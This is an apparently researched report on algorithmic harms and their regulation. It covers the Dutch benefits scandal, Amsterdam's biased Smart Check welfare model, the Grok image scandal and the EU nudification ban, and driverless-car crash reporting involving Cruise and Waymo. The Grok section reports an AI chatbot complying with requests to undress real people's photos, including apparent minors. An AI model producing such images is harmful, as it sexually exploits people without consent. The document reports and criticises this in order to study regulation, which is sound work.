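From 2018 RTL Nieuws and Trouw reported on the affair, while two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept questioning ministers. Parliament could have changed the law or forced a minister out, but it relied on the finance ministry for the facts. Even the AP, which asked for information in July 2019, met with delay and had to order a reply by 20 September, according to the finance ministry's internal note *Reactie op verzoek om inlichtingen*. By then an employee had deleted the searches by nationality, citing the EU's new privacy rules,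 so the AP could not establish how often staff had run them or what they had done with the results.

Official condemnation followed quickly. The junior minister responsible resigned in December 2019, and the AP published its findings in July 2020. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), which blamed the tax service, ministers, the courts and parliament itself. The government resigned on 15 January 2021.

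The AP fined the finance minister €2.75 million that November for three unlawful uses of nationality data (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Besluit tot boeteoplegging*, 2021). In 2022 it imposed another fine, of €3.7 million, over a blacklist of suspected fraudsters. The fines moved money from one part of the state to another and came after the practices described above had ended.

| Practice | Ended | Immediate reason |
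|---|---|---|
| Nationality as an indicator in the model | October 2018 | Retraining showed that it no longer helped to predict errors |
| Searches by nationality | June 2019 | The benefits office decided to stop, two months after the AP's visit |
| All-or-nothing recovery | October 2019 | The Council of State changed its case law |
| Keeping the second nationalities of Dutch claimants | June 2020 | The tax service finished a clean-up begun in summer 2019 |

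If the tax service's explanation is right, the indicator disappeared from the model for a technical reason, not because anyone had complained. If nationality had still helped to predict errors, the indicator would probably have stayed at least until the AP's visit.

### What an ombudsman can see

Families could show the Ombudsman their letters and debts, which was enough to establish that the tax service had treated them harshly. But the Ombudsman could not have worked out from one family's papers how the tax service had selected them. When the Ombudsman's office asked, the tax service answered that a second nationality was no reason for selection. This was true of the model, which treated people with dual nationality as Dutch. However, the model did score whether someone was Dutch at all, and the fraud team looked up second nationalities.

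France's ombudsman, the Defender of Rights, has the same difficulty. Its *Algorithms, AI systems and public services* (2024) reports relatively few complaints about algorithms, although French agencies use them for many decisions. People cannot see how an agency reached a decision, so they complain about the result rather than the algorithm. As with New York's hiring law, the small number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that the algorithms work well.

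Some complaints point to wider problems, especially those about Affelnet, an online procedure for allocating school places. Affelnet may be easier to complain about because families know it exists and can compare results with their neighbours. When a benefits office runs a risk model out of public view, people don't know about it and can't compare results.

An ombudsman can still ask an agency how it made a particular decision, and whether the official who signed it had really considered the case. The Defender of Rights doubts that human involvement is always meaningful in decisions that agencies call "partially automated". An ombudsman can detect discrimination only by comparing complainants with people who never complained, but several similar complaints can justify asking the agency for the figures needed to make that comparison.

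### The register and the coordinating supervisor

After the scandal, the Dutch government tried to make such systems easier to find. In December 2022 it opened a public Algorithm Register, where public bodies describe the systems they use, the data involved and the role of staff in decisions. The Algemene Rekenkamer, the Dutch court of audit, considers such an overview essential for controlling the risks. In 2024 it counted 433 AI systems in central government and found that only 5% were in the register.

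Registration is still largely voluntary. According to a 2023 motion in the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, the register was not binding, omitted many algorithms and revealed nothing about their content. Ministries have since promised to add more algorithms. A letter to the Tweede Kamer (2025) listed two registrations for the child protection board and one for the agency that collects fines, but these numbers mean little unless we know how many algorithms each body uses.

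People must also suspect that an algorithm was involved before they think to look it up. PPC Land's *Most Dutch people do not know their rights when algorithms decide* (2026) reports that nearly two in five people in a survey for the AP did not know they had a right to human intervention in important automated decisions. The register also covers only public bodies. The AP has warned of possible risks from debt collectors' growing use of AI, according to Nieuws.nl's *AP ziet mogelijke risico's bij inzet van AI door incassobureaus* (2026), but someone in debt cannot look up a private collector's software in the register.

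Since 2023 a unit in the AP has coordinated the supervision of algorithms. It studies risks that cut across sectors and reports on them about twice a year. The 2024 report called for vigilance from everyone, "from ministers to citizens". This is close to the CNIL's idea, though ministers can obtain much information that citizens cannot.

The unit's sixth report, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026), rates progress on registration as insufficient and calls for a legal duty on public bodies to register soon. This is a lower rating than in the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Rapportage AI- & Algoritmerisico's Nederland* of February 2025, which said only that registration needed more attention. Both reports also rate knowledge of incidents as insufficient. Incidents often stay hidden, organisations learn too little from them, and preparations for compulsory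 reporting under the AI Act are inadequate. The unit was set up partly to catch the next scandal early, but it still lacks much of the information it needs to do so.

The AP has more work and less money. *Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens ontvangt veel klachten over camera's* (Van Trigt, 2026) reports that it received over 13,500 complaints and tips about privacy in 2025, 75% more than the year before. *Bezuiniging op AP verzwakt privacytoezicht* (Monterie, 2026) gives its 2027 budget as €56.8 million, €3.1 million less than in 2026. These figures cover all the AP's work, not only its work on algorithms.

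The privacy watchdog has nevertheless kept the tax service under closer supervision. In November 2026 it reported that the service failed ten of twelve privacy checks, according to Dagblad010's *Belastingdienst voldoet niet aan privacyregels, oordeelt waakhond* (2026). The service could not show that people were meaningfully involved in decisions made with algorithms, and it did too little to prevent discrimination in automated selection. Almost six years after the government fell, a spokesperson expected that putting data protection in order everywhere would take several more years.

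### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to avoid a similar scandal by testing a model before relying on it. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model for selecting which new welfare applications to investigate. Officials hoped to investigate fewer people while finding more faulty applications. The model used 15 characteristics, such as assets and earlier benefits, and left out nationality, gender and age. The city trained it on 3,400 past investigations.

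The city's data protection officer, its personal data commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project, but the Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body of benefit recipients and advocates, did not. Its comments led the city to drop age and several other variables. In March 2022 the council nevertheless called for an end to the experiment. It argued that scoring every applicant was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The council had no veto, and the city continued the experiment.

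In the first test, on past applications, the model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag foreign applicants than Dutch ones, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. How the two groups compare also depends heavily on the measure used.

| Measure | Dutch | Foreign |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
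| Applicants flagged, among those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Foreign applicants did worse on the first three measures, but a flag against a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong. Some of this is simple arithmetic:

share of applicants flagged × share of flags that were wrong = share of applicants wrongly flagged

For foreigners, this is 0.530 × 0.333 = 0.177. The city could make both the second and the last rows equal for the two groups only if it also flagged both groups equally often. It chose to equalise the share of applicants wrongly flagged, because an unjustified investigation can mean bank checks, home visits and late payments.

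To do this, the data scientists changed the weight of each example in the training data. They gave less weight to faulty applications from people with non-Western nationalities and more to their sound ones, and did the opposite for people with Western nationalities. In tests, this removed most of the difference. It also widened the gap between parents and other applicants. The city had not checked for bias against parents, which journalists found later.

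In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the adjusted model, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had and was hardly better than they were at finding applications worth investigating. The bias had also reversed: Dutch applicants were now more likely to be wrongly flagged than foreigners, and women were 22% more likely than men.

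The city probably flagged too many applicants because it had set the threshold too low. More than half the applications in the training data had warranted investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% in practice. Lighthouse Reports found the reversal harder to explain. Chance may have contributed. If half the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men, a 22% difference would mean wrongly flagging about 146 women and 120 men. Even if the model treated both sexes alike, a gap at least that large would arise by chance in about one in 12 such trials.

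The project team wanted another year to improve the model, but in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project. He later told the city council that he would have found it hard to justify a pilot that showed such bias. The Participation Council had objected 20 months earlier, but it was the test results that persuaded him. The city estimated the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

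Outsiders know this much because the city gave journalists its code and ran their tests on data that privacy law prevented it from sharing. Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the public register's entry for Smart Check, lists the model as out of use but does not explain why. The entry, last edited in September 2025, still lists fairer treatment and better selection among the model's advantages, although the pilot two years earlier had shown neither.

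Dropping the model did not end the bias in Amsterdam's welfare checks. When the city tested its caseworkers for comparison, it found they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch applicants. Caseworkers are now choosing which applicants to check again, and the city has repeatedly postponed a promised report on their biases.

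## AI-made sexual images: a known harm that spread again

"Nudification" means using AI to turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a nude or sexual image without their consent. The harm is obvious without testing, whereas Amsterdam had to test Smart Check to find out whether it was unfair. Nudification apps first became popular in 2017 and had been downloaded more than 705 million times by 2026, according to Euronews (2026). In June 2019 the maker of one app, DeepNude, withdrew it within days of press coverage, but copies kept circulating.

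By the end of 2025, then, any company with an image generator had had years to prepare. Elon Musk's social network X included Grok, a chatbot made by his company xAI. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) examined the three annual risk reports X had produced under the act, the EU's law for large platforms. None of them assessed Grok as a risk. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material on X as a "low risk item". Vergnolle also cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year.

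### From release to restriction

On 29 December 2025, X gave users a feature for altering photographs of real people. Users typed requests such as "remove her clothes", and Grok posted the results publicly on X.

| Date | Days after release | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 5 January 2026 | 7 | Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, contacts X |
| 9 January | 11 | X limits the feature to paying users |
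| 10–11 January | 12–13 | Indonesia and Malaysia block Grok |
| 12 January | 14 | Ofcom opens a formal investigation |
| 14 January | 16 | X adds technical limits on undressing real people |
| 7 May | 129 | EU lawmakers agree to ban nudification systems |
| 2 December | 338 | The EU ban begins to apply |

X introduced the paywall on the day of Ofcom's deadline for a response, going by the dates in The Independent and in Mann (2026), *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*. X also promised to block such requests in countries where the images are illegal, according to the law firm RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images*. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reported that, despite the restrictions, Grok's separate app was still undressing people in images after 14 January.

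### Estimating the number of images

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, estimated how many images Grok had made in the first 11 days. It drew a random sample of 20,000 from a total of about 4.6 million. With the help of AI, it classified 12,995 as sexualised, including 101 that appeared to show children, according to figures in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* and The New York Times (2026). It then scaled these up:

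- All sexualised images: 12,995/20,000 × 4.6 million ≈ 3.0 million
- Sexualised images of children: 101/20,000 × 4.6 million ≈ 23,000

Sampling error hardly affects the three million figure but matters more for the smaller one, which could plausibly be anywhere between 19,000 and 28,000. Misclassified images could add to the error in both. The CCDH did not assess whether the people shown had agreed to the edits, as Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* notes, so three million is not a count of victims.

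The New York Times separately estimated that Grok posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, or about 200,000 a day. It used one AI model to find images of women among 525,000 that Grok had posted in the first week of January, and another to judge whether they were sexual. Reporters then checked a selection by hand. The CCDH's estimate, which also includes men and children, works out at about 270,000 a day, close enough to the newspaper's figure to leave little doubt about the scale.

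Outsiders could make these estimates because Grok posted its images in public. Nobody outside the company could have drawn such a sample from the separate app. But the CCDH published its figures on 22 January, eight days after X's technical limits, so the figures cannot have prompted the limits. Among the smaller studies that came earlier, Computer Weekly reports one by the research group AI Forensics, which analysed 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from the last week of December and found that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire".

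### Which powers worked within days

X could act fastest because it could change or switch off the feature itself. It still took 11 days to introduce the paywall, which reduced the number of people who could make the images but also meant X was selling the feature. The technical limits took 16 days. By then X faced public outrage, regulators and national blocks, and it is hard to say which mattered most.

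Several countries banned Grok, according to a news report carried by LexisNexis. Blocking a service is quick because a government can order internet providers to do it without first finding out how the system works or who approved it. But a block stops people from using the chatbot for homework as well as for abuse, it applies only within the country, and users can get around it with a virtual private network. It makes most sense as a temporary measure that a government lifts once the company has fixed the fault.

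App stores and payment companies could in principle act just as fast, because they can enforce their own terms without proving a crime. Their leverage is greatest over small companies that depend on them. Removing X, with its hundreds of millions of users, would be a much bigger step for an app store than removing a little-known undressing app.

The formal investigations took far longer. Ofcom (2026) welcomed X's changes but kept its investigation open to find out what had gone wrong. Burton's *UK steps up action on AI deepfakes* explains that Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and can ask a court to disrupt a service. But it first has to gather evidence and send the company a provisional decision. The law firm CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?* reported that this step alone would take a few months. The European Commission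 opened an investigation in late January, and on 3 December Vergnolle was still urging it to reach a firm decision.

Some of this delay is fair, because the company must have a chance to answer. But at the CCDH's average rate, Grok would have made about 1.1 million sexualised images in the four days that Ofcom gave X to respond. An investigation can lead to a penalty and deter other companies, but it cannot by itself stop a harm that spreads this fast. To do that, regulators need the power to order a temporary halt while they investigate.

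### What the EU ban forbids

The European Union added the ban to the AI Act through Regulation 2026/1744, the same amendment that postponed the duties for hiring tools. It covers realistic images, video and audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or show the person in sexually explicit activity, without that person's explicit consent. It also covers child sexual abuse material, for which consent is irrelevant. The rules differ according to what a company or user does:

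- A provider may not put a system on the market if its purpose is to make such material.
- A provider may not market a general image tool either, if the tool can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material without major technical changes and lacks reasonable safeguards against it.
- A deployer may not use any system for the purpose of making such material. Accidental results do not count.

The AI Act does not treat someone who uses an app outside their work as a deployer. When a teenager uses an app to make a nude image from a classmate's photograph, criminal law and the school therefore deal with the teenager, while the AI Act covers the company that supplied the app.

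The second rule is the important one for Grok, which does much more than alter photographs. The UK government has also announced a ban on nudification tools, but Burton points out that it was unclear whether this would cover multi-purpose systems. The EU's wording clearly covers them. However, it excludes realistic pictures in which someone is partly undressed but no intimate parts are visible. Many of the bikini pictures that caused the outcry in January would probably still be legal under the EU ban, although data protection law or national laws might forbid them. The CCDH's three million images are therefore a poor guide to how many the ban would have prevented.

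### Who enforces it

The Commission's AI Office supervises systems built into very large platforms, such as Grok on X, and systems whose maker also built the underlying model. National authorities supervise most of the others. If a national authority suspects a problem with a system the AI Office supervises, it can ask the office to act. The office then has up to four months to say whether it will, compared with the 16 days X took to restrict its feature in January.

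Oversight of systems inside large platforms still starts with the platform's own risk assessment under the Digital Services Act. This is a problem in X's case because its assessments left out Grok, but the AI Office can open an investigation without waiting for a better assessment. It can order changes to the system, and the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

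Much of the practical detail came late. Before Parliament's final vote, one national communications regulator told Tech Policy Press that the division of work was not yet fully settled (*EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers But Enforcement Remains Unclear*). The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines for the ban until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026), so companies have had to comply before seeing the final version.

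### From assessing a risk to detecting a practice

A platform that assesses its own risks decides which ones to describe and how serious they are. Under a ban, lawmakers have already decided that the practice is unacceptable, and an inspector only has to show that a system falls under the ban. If a website advertises that it undresses people, the advertisement may be most of the evidence the inspector needs.

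A general image tool is harder to inspect, because the inspector must also judge its safeguards. Under the law, these should match the state of the art and prevent the images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood. Suppose a filter stops 99.9% of attempts. An inspector who tries 100 times has a 90% chance of seeing no failure, yet three million attempts by users would produce about 3,000 forbidden images. The inspector therefore needs the company's records of use and complaints, as well as test results. This still involves some of the old risk assessment, but an authority can now do it and is not bound by the company's view.

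Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, found that nine of the ten most-visited dedicated nudifier sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy on the first day of the ban. The ten sites had attracted 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. According to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026), only one site, under Estonian law, appeared to have gone offline.

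Mantzarlis also tested ten sites with a photorealistic picture of a woman or man who did not exist, to avoid abusing a real person's photograph. None of the sites rejected the picture because of its content, eight began undressing it without payment, and six produced a free nude. This is strong evidence of what the sites do, but not quite proof of a breach, because the ban protects only identifiable people. Most of the sites seem to rely on users ticking a box to confirm they have consent. That is a weak defence, since the user is usually not the person in the photograph, and the amendment expects sites made for this purpose to collect consent reliably. Mantzarlis suggests letting regulators see fully how sites process pictures, or legally protecting testers who use real photographs donated by volunteers.

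### Takedown duties and seized websites

Some laws deal with the images after someone has made them. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including AI-made ones. Since May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request, and to make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. This helps a victim who finds the image quickly and knows how to complain, but the image can still spread widely within those 48 hours, and the removal rule does not stop the AI system from making another one.

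The number of removals, like a raw count of incident reports, would not show how well the law works. A useful test would be to follow a sample of requests and measure how long each image stayed up and how often it reappeared.

American authorities have also acted against whole sites. TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026) reports that the department seized domains that had published forged nude images of women. In September 2026 the Manhattan District Attorney took twelve sites offline by seizing their domain names. The sites had hosted AI-made videos of more than 1,200 people, according to *Manhattan DA takes down 12 AI deepfake porn sites* (Greig, 2026). Some victims had told prosecutors that they did not know anything could be done. A seizure protects these people too, because they do not each have to file a request, but the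 operators may return under a new name.

### Overblocking, open models and small apps

Bans on image tools can block lawful work. *Addition to the AI Act* (Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann, 2026), written on behalf of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, supported the EU ban but called for exemptions for consensual images, pictures of people who do not exist, and systems with adequate safeguards. The final text exempts all three, along with medical uses and non-realistic art. Companies may still block more than the law requires, because the ban carries a large fine only for blocking too little. An artist with the written consent of the person depicted may therefore be unable to make the image with any mainstream tool.

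Open-weight models are harder to control because anyone can download and run them, and their makers cannot switch off the copies. Mantzarlis found that at least two undressing sites sent photographs to a model they labelled as Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann argue that whoever removes a model's safeguards and builds an abusive service on it should be liable, not the original developer. The EU rules largely follow this approach. They take account of how a developer released a model and whether misusing it would require significant technical changes. The ban can therefore reach a public website that runs an open model, but it can do little about someone who runs the model at home.

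Vergnolle doubts that the EU needed a new ban when it had not yet enforced the Digital Services Act against X. This criticism is fair in Grok's case, because the Act already required X to assess and reduce the risk. But as Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann point out, the Act mainly concerns what platforms spread. A site that undresses people in photographs and sends the results only to the user may never publish anything, so a rule aimed at the tool suits that case better.

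If large companies obey the ban, some users will probably move to smaller apps, but small sites also rely on other companies' services. Researchers at Lancaster University and Dartmouth College checked 400 web addresses and identified 38 sites devoted to sexual deepfakes. The sites used services from Cloudflare, Google and Proton, according to Novaknown's *Cloudflare, Google and Proton Helped Keep 38 Deepfake-Abuse Sites Running* (2026). Authorities can press such suppliers even when they cannot find a site's owner. The Commission has already asked Apple, Google and Meta how they prevent the spread of these tools.

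A determined user will still find one, but every extra step should put off some of the people who tried Grok because it was a click away. October's 6.3 million EU visits are a baseline. If visits to the leading sites fall in 2027, regulators will have to check whether the traffic has moved to new sites before concluding that the ban works.

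## Driverless cars: compulsory crash reports and the power to recall

In the United States, companies that make or run driverless cars must report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, within days or weeks, even if nobody complains. X had no such duty to report the images Grok made. NHTSA also investigates defects and can order recalls. Some states license driverless services and can suspend those licences.

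These powers helped to take one company, Cruise, off the road in 2023. They worked less well when Waymo's robotaxis began driving past stopped school buses in 2025, because the cars hit nobody and Waymo had no crashes to report.

### Who reports which crashes

NHTSA first served its Standing General Order on 108 companies on 29 June 2021, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). The recipients included carmakers, software firms and ride-hailing companies. The order covers two kinds of technology. "Level 2" driver assistance can steer and control speed at the same time, but a human must watch the road throughout. Automated driving systems, at Levels 3 to 5, do all the driving, at least in some conditions. Waymo's robotaxis are Level 4, so they need no human ready to take over.

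A company must report a crash on a public road if the system was on during the crash or at any time in the 30 seconds before it. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets the current reporting deadlines.

| Result of the crash | Level 2 | Levels 3 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, a trip to hospital, an air bag going off, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | 5 days | 5 days |
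| A vehicle towed away | No report | 5 days |
| Other property damage likely to exceed $1,000 | No report | 15th of the next month |
| Smaller damage, if the car hit something or no other vehicle was involved | No report | 15th of the next month |

The five days start when the company has "notice" of the crash. A news story, customer complaint or lawsuit counts as notice, even if the company has not yet verified it. A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a penalty of up to $27,874 a day for each violation, capped at about $139 million for a related series of violations.

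NHTSA publishes the reports every month without personal details. Companies can also ask it to withhold the software version, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. The loss of the written account is serious for outside researchers, because the rest of the form may show that a car hit a cyclist but not how.

### Lighter or fuller reports

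The original order gave companies one day to report the most serious crashes. The 2025 amendment extended this to five days, exempted many minor collisions in which another vehicle hit the driverless car, and ended monthly filings from companies with nothing to report. In May 2026 NHTSA decided to keep the order in this form and said it planned to make the order a permanent regulation. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) estimates the industry's work at 19,208 hours a year, down from 31,319, for about 9,600 reports and updates.

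Carmakers want to report less. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), their trade association, argues that NHTSA underestimates the work of reporting because companies must examine every crash they hear of to find the ones they have to report. Carmakers sent NHTSA about 18,000 crash claims and notices a year from 2018 to 2022 under an older reporting rule. Level 2 systems were available in roughly half of new vehicles by the 2025 model year. The association wants to exempt Level 2 systems and cut the 30-second window to five seconds, as in an international regulation it cites.

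NHTSA rejected both changes. Level 2 reports had informed many investigations, and the longer window allows for confusion while a human takes back control. With a five-second window, a company would not have to report a crash if its system had handed control to the driver six seconds earlier.

Consumer Reports (2026) wants fuller reports and identifies a gap in the rule on notice. It cites a National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation of two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise, a Level 2 system. The NTSB investigates accidents but cannot order recalls. Ford collected data from its cars to evaluate the system, but had not designed the data link to transmit crash information. It learned of a death in San Antonio two weeks later from a social media post, and of one in Philadelphia a month later, when the NTSB contacted the company.

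NHTSA replied that notice already includes information from any source, but a company that has not set up its cars to report crashes may have no such information. Consumer Reports proposes that a company able to monitor its vehicles should have to look for crashes as well as report those it hears about. This would add work for carmakers, but they would no longer benefit from not looking.

NHTSA also declined to collect data on near misses, which aviation gathers through confidential reports, or on the number of miles each fleet drives. Both omissions limited what it could learn about Waymo.

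### Cruise and the missing part of the story

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless car. The car belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. It braked, hit her and stopped. But its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over, dragging the woman underneath it for about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with serious injuries.

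More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators the next day, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise later hired to investigate. Cruise's representatives planned to play the video without describing what it showed. A poor internet connection interrupted the video, and none of them mentioned the dragging. Cruise also left it out of its compulsory reports to NHTSA.

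California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses driverless cars, said it had seen the video only up to the first stop. It learned about the dragging from another government agency, asked Cruise for the rest of the recording and received it on 13 October. Cruise maintained that it had shown the whole video at the first meeting. On 24 October, 22 days after the crash, the department suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without a human driver. Its main reasons were that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented their safety.

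Two days later Cruise halted its driverless service across the country. In early November it recalled 950 cars to change their software so that they would stay where they were after a collision of this kind. By then the cars were no longer carrying passengers, so the suspension had protected the public before the recall did.

The penalties came much later, in 2024, when Cruise agreed to pay $112,500 to California's utilities regulator, $1.5 million to NHTSA over its incomplete reports, and $500,000 in a criminal case over a false report. These payments totalled about $2.1 million, while General Motors had put more than $10 billion into the company. That December, General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service, citing the cost of expanding it and growing competition. Losing its permits and the public's trust probably mattered far more to Cruise than the fines.

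Cruise was not candid despite its duty to report, and the department found out only because it could compare Cruise's account with what another agency knew. NHTSA likewise checks companies' reports against police reports, news stories and consumer complaints. These checks work best for crashes on busy streets and are less likely to catch a company that misreports a minor collision in an empty car park.

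Waymo handled a later crash differently. On 23 January 2026 one of its cars struck a child near a primary school in Santa Monica. Waymo told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report on 28 January, the last day allowed.

### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing. Waymo's cars could already stop for these buses, but after a software release dated 20 August 2025, some of them stopped and then drove on too early.

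Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the notice a manufacturer must file with NHTSA when it recalls a product, explains how two features combined to cause this. The cars had a rule to avoid blocking "priority vehicles", including buses. The August release changed how they predicted what other road users would do. A car waiting for a school bus could now calculate that it was blocking the bus, and move off to make way. Passing a school bus is a known danger, but Waymo evidently had not foreseen that a rule for making way for buses would lead its cars to do so.

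On 22 September, Waymo's own monitoring detected the first known case of one of its cars passing a stopped school bus. According to WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*, an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo driving around a school bus that month. In Austin, Texas, the school district had cameras on its buses to catch drivers who ignore the stop arm. The district documented 19 cases, including one in which a student was still crossing.

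| Date | Days after first known case | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 22 September 2025 | 0 | Waymo's monitoring records the first known case |
| 17 October | 25 | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 30 October | 38 | Waymo decides to send out an urgent software change |
| 5–17 November | 44–56 | All 3,067 affected cars receive it |
| 10 December | 79 | Waymo files the recall |
| 12 January 2026 | 112 | Another Waymo passes a school bus in Austin |
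| 9 November | 413 | NHTSA opens an inquiry into whether the recall worked |

NHTSA opened its investigation because of a news report, not a crash report. It had evidence of one incident, but because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, it judged that similar incidents had probably happened before. Topka, the director of NHTSA's defects office, later emailed Waymo to ask about the Austin cases and whether the company planned a recall. NHTSA followed with a formal request for information on 3 December.

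Waymo had repaired the software before it filed the recall, but the filing still put the cause, the dates and 12 traffic citations on the public record and gave NHTSA a stated remedy to check.

### Whether the fix held

Waymo's cars continued to pass school buses. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of one incident. Just before eight in the morning on 12 January 2026, a Waymo with nobody inside approached a bus picking up students in Austin. The car stopped and queried a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

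This failure had a different cause from the one in the recall. Waymo had changed the rule that made cars move out of a bus's way, but here the car sent the right query to a person, who answered it wrongly. A software change can remove one cause of a dangerous behaviour without stopping the behaviour, so a regulator has to keep counting how often it happens after the repair.

According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), NHTSA opened a "recall query" covering 2,895 vehicles in November 2026, and most of the violations had happened after Waymo reported the remedy complete. The article also mentions the 19 cases in Austin and six in Atlanta. But the Austin district had counted its 19 before the recall, so these figures cannot be used to work out how many cases came afterwards.

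St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* that Waymo replied that it had received no school bus citation since March 2026. This is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than it sounds because the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run, and a car can pass a bus without getting a citation, as happened in the first known case. Better evidence would be the number of times Waymo's cars met a stopped school bus and the share of those times that they waited until the end of the stop.

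### Crashes per mile

The same problem of missing denominators affects the published crash reports. Suppose one fleet reports 20 crashes and another reports 50. The second looks worse until someone adds the distances:

- First fleet: 20 crashes ÷ 2 million miles = 10 per million miles
- Second fleet: 50 crashes ÷ 10 million miles = 5 per million miles

The fleet that reports more crashes has half the crash rate of the other. Even this comparison is fair only if both fleets drive on similar roads and report crashes equally well.

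NHTSA defends its refusal to collect mileage by describing the order as an early warning system, not a scorecard, and it can ask for mileage when it investigates. This is a reasonable way to look for defects, since a single bad crash can justify an inquiry. But the public has only the list of crashes, and newspapers will keep comparing its totals. The carmakers' association also complains that the data do not account for miles driven, but none of its recommended changes would add mileage.

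Waymo publishes its mileage, so its crash rate can be properly compared with that of human drivers. Kusano and colleagues (2025), in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, examined 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver up to January 2025, in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. They took Waymo's crashes from its reports under the Standing General Order, and those of human drivers from police records for the same areas. They excluded freeways and adjusted for where in each city Waymo drives and for minor injuries that people never report to the police.

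Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes involving a suspected serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The 95% confidence interval runs from 39% to 99%, so the size of the benefit is uncertain, but chance is unlikely to explain all of it. Crashes that injured pedestrians were 92% less frequent.

The researchers worked for Waymo, and their result depends partly on their estimate of how many crashes by human drivers go unreported. A reasonable change to that estimate could alter the figures for minor injuries, but it would hardly explain a gap as large as the one for pedestrians. The study covers too few miles to show whether the cars reduce deaths. About 1.2 people die per 100 million miles driven in the United States, which gives about 0.7 expected deaths over Waymo's distance. A fleet no safer than average would therefore have about an even chance of recording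 none.

The comparison also ended seven months before the software release that caused the school bus problem. An average over several years can hide one bad release, and a count of collisions does not include a car that passes a bus without hitting a child. Waymo's cars can therefore be much safer than human drivers overall and still have a fault that needs a recall. In 2026 the company raised its estimate to 95% fewer serious crashes. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) quotes that figure while describing two more such faults.

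### Why regulators and companies could act within weeks

A crash has a specific time and place and often leaves witnesses, damage and a police report, so people can usually establish that it happened before anyone understands the software. The same is true when a bus camera records a car driving past, but a rejected job applicant has no comparable evidence.

Licensing gives a state a quick way to stop a service. After Waymo's cars repeatedly entered closed freeway lanes in autumn 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned them from all the state's freeways, calling the danger an "imminent hazard". Waymo's recall documents list eight such incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none involving a collision or injury. The department could act before a worker was hurt and without first establishing why the software had failed.

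The companies can also change a whole fleet remotely. Waymo owns its robotaxis, so it did not have to persuade thousands of owners to visit a garage. It updated 3,067 cars in 12 days and could have gone back to an older release if the new one had caused problems. But remote updates can also spread new faults quickly, as the August release had done.

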